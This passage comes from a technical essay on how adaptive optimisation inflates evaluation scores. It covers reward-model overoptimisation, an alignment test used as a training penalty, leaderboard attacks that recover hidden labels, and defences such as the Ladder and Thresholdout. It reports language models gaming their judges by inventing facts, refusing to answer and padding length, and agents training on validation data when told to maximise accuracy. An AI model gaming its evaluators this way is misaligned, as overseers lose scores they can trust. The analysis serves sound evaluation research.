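A planner can violate these conditions without knowing that the evaluator has a flaw. Suppose 90 of 100 plans have the usual error SD of 1, but the other ten are of a kind that the evaluator scores less accurately, with an error SD of 3. One of those ten has the highest score in about three searches out of four, so a planner that models its next 100 proposals on the last winner will usually move to plans with larger errors. If all 100 new plans have an error SD of 3, the winner scores 7.93 on average but is worth only 0.79 on average. The analyst's shrinkage factor of 0.5 gives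 an estimate of 3.96, whereas the correct factor is now 0.1. This can happen even if the analyst estimated the noise perfectly on the original plans.

Shrinkage fails under this kind of drift, but an independent held-out score still averages 0.79. That score becomes biased only if information about the held-out errors reaches the planner, and reporting the score to the planner is enough. Suppose a fixed set of held-out questions happens to overrate a plan by 0.8. The planner sees the high score and makes a small edit that leaves most of the answers unchanged. If the edited plan keeps 90% of the error, its expected error on those questions is 0.72, not zero. Further edits that keep whatever raises the score will add to this error. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that the gap between measured and true performance can in principle become large when an AI research agent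 repeatedly queries one validation set. Cross-fitting fails in the same way if the planner saw all the stored scores before designing its plans, because none of them is then held out.

A planner can also bias a held-out score it has never seen, by predicting errors that both evaluators make. Suppose two evaluators have error SDs of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because half of the error variance comes from flaws they share. After an ordinary search, half of the winner's overstatement survives re-scoring. But if the planner builds its error of 6 entirely from a shared flaw, the second evaluator also gives the plan 6 on average. A decision maker who assumes the errors are independent would combine the two scores with the prior and raise the estimate from 3 to 4. If the error comes from a flaw that only the first evaluator has, none of it survives. The correlation is the same in both cases, so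 the decision maker cannot use it to determine how much of an engineered error will remain.

Comparing the judges' scores does not help either. Afrin and Shihab show that adding any amount to a plan's quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. A good plan can therefore get the same scores as a worse one that every judge overrates equally. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about the errors.

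Shared flaws of this kind appear in experiments. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. Even when a strong judge supplied the training scores, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. A held-out judge using the same rubrics would also have overlooked what they left out.

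### One test used in two ways

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an *aligned* AI model (one that pursues the goals its developers intend), but only 10% of the ideas work. 90% of aligned models pass a certain test, and so do 10% of misaligned ones. The developer could use the test in two ways.

In the first procedure, the developer trains a model with a randomly chosen idea and runs the test at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and repeats the process until a model passes. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

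In the other procedure, the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Suppose that every model that fails has a close variant that passes and is no more or less aligned. Training will probably find that variant, because a small change is enough to remove the penalty. All 1,000 models then pass, but only 100 are aligned, so a model that passes still has about a 10% chance of being aligned.

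The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% depends on a guess about what training will produce. Ordinary model development lies between the two procedures, since developers use validation scores from past attempts to decide what to try next.

The 50% also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, and ideas from one research community probably share assumptions. In the extreme case, either all the ideas work, with a probability of 10%, or none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is 1.2%. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the search, the accepted model is aligned 10% of the time, no more often than under training with the penalty. A developer with correlated ideas should treat each failure as evidence against the remaining ones.

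The test also achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

A further objection is that training on an imperfect test is sometimes the better choice. In both procedures,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

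Training on the test usually lowers the ratio on the right, but it may raise the odds before the test. With random draws, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. Suppose that a test is hard to fake early in training and that a model's values, once formed, tend to persist. Training on the test from the start might then produce aligned models 60% of the time, which is better than 50% even if every finished model passes and the test result is no longer informative. Random draws also require more training runs. Only 18% of randomly drawn models pass, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that does. A developer who can afford only one run has more reason to use the test during training.

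This objection concerns the quality of the model and does not solve the estimation problem. A developer who trains on a test still needs other evidence to find out whether the model is aligned 60% of the time or 10%.

### When is best-of-N non-adaptive?

Best-of-N resembles discarding failed models, because it draws plans and keeps one without changing how it draws the next. But it is non-adaptive only if the generator that supplies the plans is too. Suppose earlier training against the same evaluator has added 2 to the error of each of the generator's plans, with no change in true values. The best of 100 plans now scores 5.55, but its true value is still 1.77. Shrinking toward the original prior mean of 0 gives 2.77, which overstates the true value by 1. An analyst who re-estimates the prior mean from the new scores will mistake the shift for real quality and get 3.77, which overstates it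 by 2.

A generator can adapt to the evaluator without any change to its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) emphasises changes that persist between calls, such as a revised prompt, a stored memory or a tuned selection rule. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed. Anyone who later ran best-of-N with that prompt would sample from a generator already adapted to the judge.

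When the generator is fixed, a simple statistical model can work well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from one fixed model. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, made by a large reward model. The true gain, as scored by the large model, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy information. Their theory assumes that the original generator's choices and the choice of which answers to compare are both independent of the true values.

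*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-N from a fixed generator with reinforcement learning against the same reward models. In one pairing of generator and reward model, formatting contributed nothing to the unsupported gain in score after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but accounted for 35% of it after 600. Best-of-N showed no such effect because it could choose only among answers that the original model produced, whereas reinforcement learning made a rewarded feature more common in the answers.

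### Optimised and held-out scores in experiments

The standard early experiment is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true value, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original distribution by the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With d for this distance, the true score followed

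- d(α − βd) for best-of-N,
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rose, peaked and then fell while the optimised score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to searches over up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A true score that falls as the measured score rises contradicts the normal model behind ordinary shrinkage. No shrinkage factor between 0 and 1 can correct for this, because every such factor turns a higher measured score into a higher estimate.

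However, a falling true score does not prove that the planner adapted, because best-of-N from a fixed generator also produced one. At the same optimised score, best-of-N and reinforcement learning gave similar true scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those on which the reward models were trained. They did not expect their models to actively manipulate the evaluator, because they considered them too weak.

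In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to score the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored answers to a separate set of questions, but training never used Sonnet's scores. The last two columns of the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Model size (parameters) | Highest held-out score | Late held-out score | Late score from the training judge |
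|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 68.5% |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 70.1% |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 66.3% |
| Science | 8 billion | 67.5% | 50.4% | 87.6% |
| Science | 4 billion | 63.2% | 41.6% | 88.2% |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 34.4% | 82.5% |

In the largest medical run, the held-out score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The highest held-out score is the best of about 30 checkpoints, so the optimiser's curse slightly exaggerates the drops measured from it, but it is unlikely to explain the drops of 16 to 22 points in science.

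Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift a curve up or down without bending it. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change along with the answers. A second experiment gives more direct evidence of adaptation. When the training judge's score counted only a random half of the criteria at each step, the largest model's held-out science score fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5. The fixed scoring target therefore probably contributed to the decline.

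Mahmoud and colleagues measured how the errors changed during training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of the medical criteria. They then trained a model against GPT-4o-mini and, every 25 steps, looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end of training. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

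Some new credits would be wrong even without adaptation, because a random error by the judge can change a criterion from "not met" to "met". But the rise in their share during training is hard to explain by chance alone. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and showed no upward trend.

An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to which errors a planner will find. Wang and colleagues trained language models against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, that were both right on 79.8% of test comparisons. Models trained against the Qwen-based one invented details about non-existent laws, novels or companies in 97% to 100% of probes. Those trained against the Llama-based one learned to avoid answering. The share of plain factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one starting model and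 from 21% to 98% for the other.

Held-out quality levelled off in these runs instead of collapsing, probably because the training penalised large departures from the original model. But the optimised score still became less informative. In one run, 93% of the gain in that score was real at step 50, as measured by two larger reward models, but only 61% was real at step 600. An analyst who set the shrinkage factor early in training would have greatly overestimated the real gain at the end.

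Wang and colleagues also trained on the lower of the two reward models' scores, so that an answer had to score well on both. Judges then preferred the trained model's answers to the original ones 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% after training on a single reward model. The answers had grown to an average of 728 tokens (word fragments), which suggests that the planner had exploited a tendency of both reward models to score longer answers higher.

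The decline can begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with a score that did not track correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the optimised score rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. That sample is small, but a larger test after training confirmed the drop in accuracy. On 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers wrong and only 4 wrong answers right. The model's answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

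Not every adaptive search produces this pattern. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that compete in data-science contests by repeatedly revising their solutions. In earlier work on such agents, choosing the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Noisy validation scores would lead even a non-adaptive search to miss the best solution, but many took the gap as a sign that the agents had overfitted the validation data.

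AIRA2 separates these explanations by dividing the labelled data once into a training set, a search set and a selection set. The agents see their scores on the search set but never its labels, and the selection set is used only to pick the final solution. With this split, the agents' average percentile rank on 30 contests rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the evaluation, not memorised data, had caused most of the apparent overfitting. Their agents adapted to the search scores for three days and still improved on unseen test data, though the rankings do not measure how much the search scores overstated the solutions' quality.

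## How much can a planner learn from repeated scores?

The AIRA2 agents kept improving on unseen data, but a planner can in principle learn enough from repeated scores on one set of items to inflate its results badly. *Adaptive data analysis* studies how accurate answers from a data set remain when each question may depend on earlier answers.

When the test set is fixed, the error from the chance selection of its items recurs in every score, as systematic error does, so a planner can learn about it.

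### Why the usual bound fails

Suppose someone fixes k plans in advance, and an evaluator measures the accuracy of each on the same n test items. For a single plan, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score is off by more than ε to 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k scores is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this limit to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

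With 4,000 items, ε is 2.1 percentage points for one plan, 3.5 for 400 plans and 4.7 for a million. This possible error grows only like √(log k / n) for k plans and n items, so a fixed list of plans can be very long before the scores become unreliable.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a plan that does not depend on the test items, but a plan that responds to earlier scores does, because the items determined those scores. The bound could still hold if k counted every plan the planner might have proposed after any possible sequence of scores. But a test with 4,000 items has 4,001 possible scores, so there are 4,001⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 400 scores. With that number in place of k, ε is about 64 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

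Freedman's paradox, from a simulation published in 1983, shows that even a little adaptivity can cause trouble. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe the procedure, in which an analyst selects the variables that seem related to an outcome, then fits a model to them on the same data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, uses the example of explaining blood pressure by what people eat.

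Suppose a researcher records the blood pressure of 1,000 people and their intake of 100 foods, none of which has any effect. The researcher keeps the foods whose correlation with blood pressure is more than one standard error from zero, and about 32 pass by chance. A model fitted to these foods explains about 8% of the variation in blood pressure, whereas 32 foods chosen in advance would explain about 3%. The standard significance test assumes that the researcher chose the foods in advance, so it gives such a strong result a probability of less than one in 100,000. In a new group of people, the same model would explain none of the variation.

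### A leaderboard of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show the same effect with scores alone. In a machine-learning contest, teams submit answers to a set of test items and see their accuracy on a public leaderboard, but the correct answers, or labels, stay hidden. Suppose there are 4,000 items with yes-or-no labels, and someone chose the labels by tossing a coin. Nobody can predict such labels, so every method has a true accuracy of 50% on new items. A team then does the following:

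1. It submits 400 lists of random guesses and notes their scores.
2. It keeps the lists that scored at least 50%, which will be about 200 of them.
3. It submits one more list, which gives each item the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

The last list has a reported accuracy of about 57%. To see why, start with the scores of the random lists, which vary around 50% with an SD of 1/(2√4000), or 0.79 percentage points. The upper half of a normal distribution averages √(2/π), or 0.80, SDs above the mean, so the kept lists average 50.63%. On any one item, 200 kept lists therefore cast about 101.26 correct votes on average, 1.26 more than half. The number of correct votes has an SD of √200/2, or 7.07. The majority is right with probability

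Φ(1.26 / 7.07) = Φ(0.178) = 57.1%.

For k random lists and n labels, the same steps give

Φ(√(k / πn)) ≈ ½ + 0.225 × √(k/n).

The error now grows like √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). The next table compares this method with best-of-N, which reports the highest-scoring random list.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority of the kept lists | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
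| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

Best-of-N benefits from the luck of only one list, while the majority vote combines the small amount of information in each score. Only the vote's last submission is adaptive. With 400 random lists, that submission's score is 7.1 points too high, twice the error that the bound for 400 fixed plans allows.

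Blum and Hardt prove that the method reaches an error of order √(k/n) with probability at least 2/3 if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n. The contest platform Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, which is far more precise than the proof requires. Blum and Hardt also simulated a contest with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. The final list scored well above 50% on those 4,000 but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000.

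A team that sees exact scores can do even better by changing one answer at a time. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong, so 4,001 submissions reveal all 4,000 labels.

An evaluator therefore needs much more test data when a planner adapts its plans to earlier scores. Keeping all the errors within one percentage point for 10,000 fixed plans takes about 65,000 labels. Keeping the majority vote's overstatement that small after 10,000 random lists would take about five million.

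### Can a cleverer evaluator avoid the problem?

An evaluator can accurately answer many more adaptive查询 queries if it adds suitable noise to each average it reports. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* for *statistical queries*, which ask what fraction of a population has some property, such as the fraction of all possible items that a model answers correctly. An answer is accurate if it lies within a small fixed margin of the truth. With n data points, an evaluator that reports plain averages can accurately answer only about n adaptive queries in the worst case, while one that adds noise can answer about n².

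Noisy averages can accurately answer about n² adaptive queries from n samples, and no practical method can do much better in general. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that no computationally efficient evaluator can stay accurate on more than about n³ adaptive queries in the worst case. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to about n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. If the queries are fixed in advance, plain averages can accurately answer a number of them that grows almost exponentially with n.

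Both proofs construct a planner that finds out which data points the evaluator holds. They use *fingerprinting codes*, which were originally a way to trace pirated films. Each customer gets a copy with different hidden marks, and the marks in a pirated copy identify at least one of the customers who leaked it, even if several combined their copies. In the proofs, the data points correspond to the customers and the evaluator's answers correspond to the pirated copy, so accurate answers reveal a data point that the evaluator used. The planner excludes this point from later queries and repeats the process. Once it has identified nearly the whole sample, it can choose a query for which that sample is badly unrepresentative.

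Like most of cryptography, the proofs assume that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). The planner needs them to encrypt its queries so that the evaluator can't see how a query treats points outside the evaluator's sample. The data must also have enough attributes that a sample can't cover most of the possible combinations. An evaluator with unlimited computing time could answer far more queries, but Steinke and Ullman show that even that evaluator fails when the number of attributes is of order n².

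One objection is that the planner in these proofs has access to the true distribution of the data, so it doesn't need to query the evaluator. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage by having one algorithm choose the distribution and another, which has no information about it, choose the queries. The hardness result still holds, but only under the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible.

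The n² limit cannot be treated as a safe number of queries for a real test, because it leaves out constants that depend on the required accuracy. An evaluator that reports plain averages can fail after far fewer queries, as the leaderboard example shows. The theorems also apply only to evaluators that must answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt avoid the limit with a mechanism that reports a new score only when it clearly improves on the best so far.

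### ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers have reused some test sets for many years, and two studies from 2019 found that this did much less damage than the worst case would suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two popular collections of labelled images, made by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 test.

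The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause these drops. If developers had gradually fitted their models to the old test images, part of each improvement on the old test should have disappeared on the new one. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one, and the models' order hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

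*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers over one hundred Kaggle contests. During a contest, teams see their scores on a public part of the test data. Kaggle uses a private part only once, to decide the final ranking. Comparing the public and private rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

There are exceptions. In a contest about detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents large gaps between public and private scores as signs of overfitting, but it picked some of its contests because their gaps were the largest. A gap can also arise because one part of the test data happens to be harder.

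The small number of scores per team may explain part of the good record. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a contest where 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, about nine per team, and the public part had 3,600 items. Even the majority-vote method would gain only about one percentage point from nine scores on that many yes-or-no labels.

Another explanation is that models built for the same benchmark give similar answers. If two equally good models disagree on a share d of the n items, the difference between their scores due to luck has an SD of about √(d/n). With 4,000 items, this is 1.12 percentage points for two random lists, which disagree on half of the items, but only 0.35 points for two models that disagree on 5%. A researcher choosing between similar models therefore gains less from luck and learns less about the hidden labels from each score.

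How much a planner can learn from repeated scores also depends on the number of possible answers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest with abstract visual puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. If the tasks had been yes-or-no questions, far fewer exact scores could have revealed every answer. But a random answer to an ARC puzzle is almost certainly wrong, so random guessing would have taught a team almost nothing.

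### Recent studies of reused benchmarks

Some recent evidence concerns the ordinary optimiser's curse more than adaptivity. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, by test score. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared the choice made on the test set with the choice made on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 on a smaller language task. It hardly changed the models' ranking, and in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it gave no gain, nearly always because both choices were the same.

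These results are reassuring about best-of-30, but random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search that does could produce larger gaps.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is about the voting site Chatbot Arena, where some companies could test several versions of a language model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points on the site's scale. The researchers then submitted several versions to the real site and confirmed the advantage, even with identical or nearly identical versions. A company can benefit without an adaptive planner by publishing only its highest score.

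AI research agents do respond to earlier scores, but they have so far overfitted less than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested agents that revised and retrained models for up to several hundred rounds on eight data sets. When the agents saw only validation scores, their validation and held-out results stayed close throughout.

The explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. The researchers summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A summary that short can carry little information about the validation items, so most of the gain must have come from sound general choices.

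A reused evaluation set can still lead to many wrong individual decisions. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to a program that predicts forest types, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. They used the same items in every round to choose which change to adopt. The simplest rule was to adopt the best-scoring proposal if it beat the current version. Under this rule, with 2,000 items, 19% of the adopted changes brought no improvement on held-out data. Even so, the final program was 7.0 percentage points better than the original, and the reused items overstated this gain by only 0.4 points.

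Most of the false improvements in this experiment probably came from choosing among many noisy scores rather than from adaptivity. A stricter rule that corrected for the number of tests but not for adaptivity adopted no useless changes in any of its 30 runs.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports results for GEPA, a program for improving the instructions and software around an AI agent. GEPA raised scores on a first set of tasks, but its changes helped little or did harm when new tasks arrived. This is weaker evidence of overfitting to particular items, because the new tasks may also have required different skills.

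The reassuring results mostly come from benchmarks with a single overall score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks that report separate scores for five to ten tasks. They adapted Blum and Hardt's example by replacing random guesses with random *routers*, which send each question to one of two language models. After scoring 2,048 or 32,768 routers, depending on the benchmark, they built a final router that followed the majority of those that had scored well.

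They compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the planner received a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry had at least matched it on every task and beaten it on at least one. In the second, the planner received a router's overall score only when it set a new record. The table shows how often the final router beat all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

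| Benchmark | False winners with task scores | False winners with overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. Allouah and Duchi also prove that, with one criterion, the test set needed to track the best score among k adaptive plans can grow as slowly as log k. If users can weight the criteria freely, the required size grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches order √k. More criteria create more ways for a plan to be the best, so even an evaluator that reports only improvements reveals more information. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

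### What would bring a planner closer to the worst case?

A capable planner could collect far more scores than a human team. A program that submits one list of guesses a minute would have about 10,000 scores after a week, enough to get 81% of the 4,000 random labels right. Larger test sets reduce the overstatement, but they must grow in proportion to the number of scores to keep it constant.

A planner could also make better use of each score. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse often does little harm because researchers mainly check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the previous best. A planner that records every score can also learn from failures, and can combine thousands of differences that are individually too small to notice. It can also choose plans for what it can learn from their scores. The random lists in the leaderboard example are useless as predictions, but their scores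 are informative because the lists differ so much. Researchers who want a good model rarely submit such lists.

A planner can also use strategies that have no short description. For example, a program can store and submit a list of 4,000 memorised labels as easily as it can a sensible model, even though the list is useless on new items.

Greater capability could also reduce overfitting, because a planner that is good at finding real improvements has less need to exploit chance features of the test items. The agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* could have submitted uninformative models to learn about the validation set, but they showed no sign of overfitting under a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches.

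The same agents behaved differently when the researchers told them to do whatever it took to maximise validation accuracy and let them see the validation examples. They often trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. For several tasks, the researchers had also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. The researchers changed the instruction and the access together, so the experiment does not show how much an agent with the same instruction would overfit if it saw only scores.

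## What do secrecy and query limits achieve?

The agents in the last experiment could train on validation examples only because the researchers let them see those examples. Hiding the test items prevents this, but every score still reveals a little about them, as the leaderboard of coin tosses showed. An evaluator can therefore keep the test valid for longer by releasing scores less often or by putting less information into each one.

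### Counting the possible answers

Dwork and colleagues turn this principle into a bound by counting the plans a planner could propose. Suppose the planner has received b bits of answers about a test set. A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit, and an exact score on 4,000 items is about 12 bits, because it has 4,001 possible values. There are at most 2ᵇ sequences of b bits, and each leads the planner to one particular next plan. So before anyone draws the test items, there are at most 2ᵇ plans the planner could propose next.

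Let β be the chance that a plan fixed in advance gets a misleading score. The chance that at least one of the 2ᵇ possible plans gets a misleading score is at most 2ᵇ × β, so the chance that the proposed plan gets one is also at most 2ᵇ × β. This bound still holds if the planner uses random numbers, because the argument applies to every set of random numbers it might draw.

Hoeffding's inequality, from the previous section, gives β = 2 exp(−2ε²n) for an error of more than ε on n items. Setting 2ᵇ × β to 5% and solving for ε gives

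ε = √((b ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n).

The table applies this formula to a test with 4,000 items.

| Earlier answers | Bits | Possible error of the next score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1 |
| One exact score | 12 | 3.9 |
| Ten exact scores | 120 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts | 1,000 | 29.5 |
| 1,000 verdicts, of which at most two are failures | 19 | 4.6 |

A decision maker who can accept an error of five points can receive up to 23 bits of feedback from the test. That is enough for 23 pass-or-fail verdicts or one exact score, since two scores would take 24 bits. Each further bit requires about 139 more test items, or about 3,500 if the error must stay within one point.

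Contest organisers often round scores, but rounding to the nearest 1.6 points still leaves about 64 possible scores, so each score reveals up to 6 bits instead of 12. Answers that are nearly always the same reveal much less, as the last row of the table shows. If at most two of 1,000 verdicts are failures, only 500,501 sequences are possible, so all 1,000 verdicts together reveal at most 19 bits.

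These figures are upper limits, and the actual error can be much smaller, as it was for the majority vote in the coin-toss example.

### SparseValidate

SparseValidate, one of two methods that Dwork and colleagues propose for reusing held-out data, relies directly on rare failures:

1. The decision maker sets a limit of m questions and B failures.
2. The planner asks a yes-or-no question about the held-out data, for example whether a plan's accuracy there is more than five points below its accuracy on the training data. A "yes" counts as a failure.
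3. The evaluator answers yes or no and reveals nothing else.
4. After m questions or B failures, the evaluator stops answering.

If every question would produce a false failure with probability at most β when fixed in advance, then with m questions and B failures, an adaptively chosen question does so with probability at most mᴮ × β. For 1,000 questions and two failures, this factor is a million (or 500,501 by the exact count), but β shrinks exponentially as the test set grows. With 4,000 items, a plan that is truly as accurate as its training result suggests has about a two-in-a-billion chance of scoring five points below that result. Multiplied by 500,501, this is still only 0.1%, so a failure is strong evidence that the plan overfitted the training data.

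A researcher could also ask questions that aren't about averages, such as whether analysing the held-out data selects roughly the same variables as analysing the training data. But a failure shows only that the training result is wrong, not what the right figure is. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate data set to find the right figure. The method also suits only planners that rarely overfit, because frequent overfitting soon uses up the allowed failures.

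### The Ladder

Contestants want a number instead of a verdict. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards that need to show only the best result so far:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η.
2. A team submits a plan, and the evaluator scores it on the hidden items.
3. If the score beats the last reported score by more than η, the evaluator reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
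4. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the last reported score.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there is room for only about 1/η improvements, however many plans the team submits. A list of when the improvements happened and what their scores were describes the entire exchange. For k submissions, Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

With a suitable step size, the reported score is, with high probability, within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true value of the best plan submitted so far. If the leaderboard reports exact scores, the error can reach order √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n), even for plans fixed in advance.

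The guarantee is weak without a lot of data. With 1,000 submissions and a step of five points, the formula gives 358 bits, so the reported score could be wrong by up to 23 points on 4,000 items and 9 points on 100,000. If all 1,000 scores were reported exactly, the counting argument would allow an error of 24 points on 100,000 items.

The Ladder did much better than this in Blum and Hardt's simulation with random labels. Its final score was no more inflated than the best random list's score would be by luck, because each new record makes another one less likely. They used a version without a fixed step, in which a plan must beat the current best by more than one standard error of the difference. For two plans that disagree on 5% of 4,000 items, that margin is 0.35 percentage points, so the leaderboard can still register modest improvements. When they rescored the 1,785 submissions from a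 real Kaggle contest with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, nevertheless found sequences of submissions that severely overfit the Ladder when the test set is small.

The Ladder also protects a single ranking better than several at once. In experiments with random routers, Allouah and Duchi tried reporting only improvements of more than half a percentage point. On the HELM Capabilities benchmark, the share of false winners fell from 56% to 8% when the planner saw only overall records, but from 93% to 67% when it saw task scores. Larger margins reduced the share further but also hid real improvements.

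### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' other method, Thresholdout, can give numerical answers to many questions if the training data usually give the right answer. The evaluator has a training set, which the planner can see, and a held-out set, which it can't. The decision maker chooses a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget B.

1. The planner submits a plan, and the evaluator calculates its average score on each set.
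2. The evaluator compares the difference between the two averages with T, after adding a little random noise to T.
3. If the difference is smaller, the evaluator reports the training average. The planner already knew this number, so it learns only that the two averages are close.
4. If the difference is larger, the evaluator reports the held-out average with fresh noise added and deducts one from the budget.
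5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means replacing any one held-out item would barely change the probability of any answer. The planner therefore learns little about individual items and cannot fit its plans closely to them.

The guarantee covers m adaptively chosen plans. With probability 1 − β, every answer lies within τ of the true average as long as the planner has overfitted the training data fewer than B times. The number of held-out items required is of order

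B × ln(m/β) / τ²,

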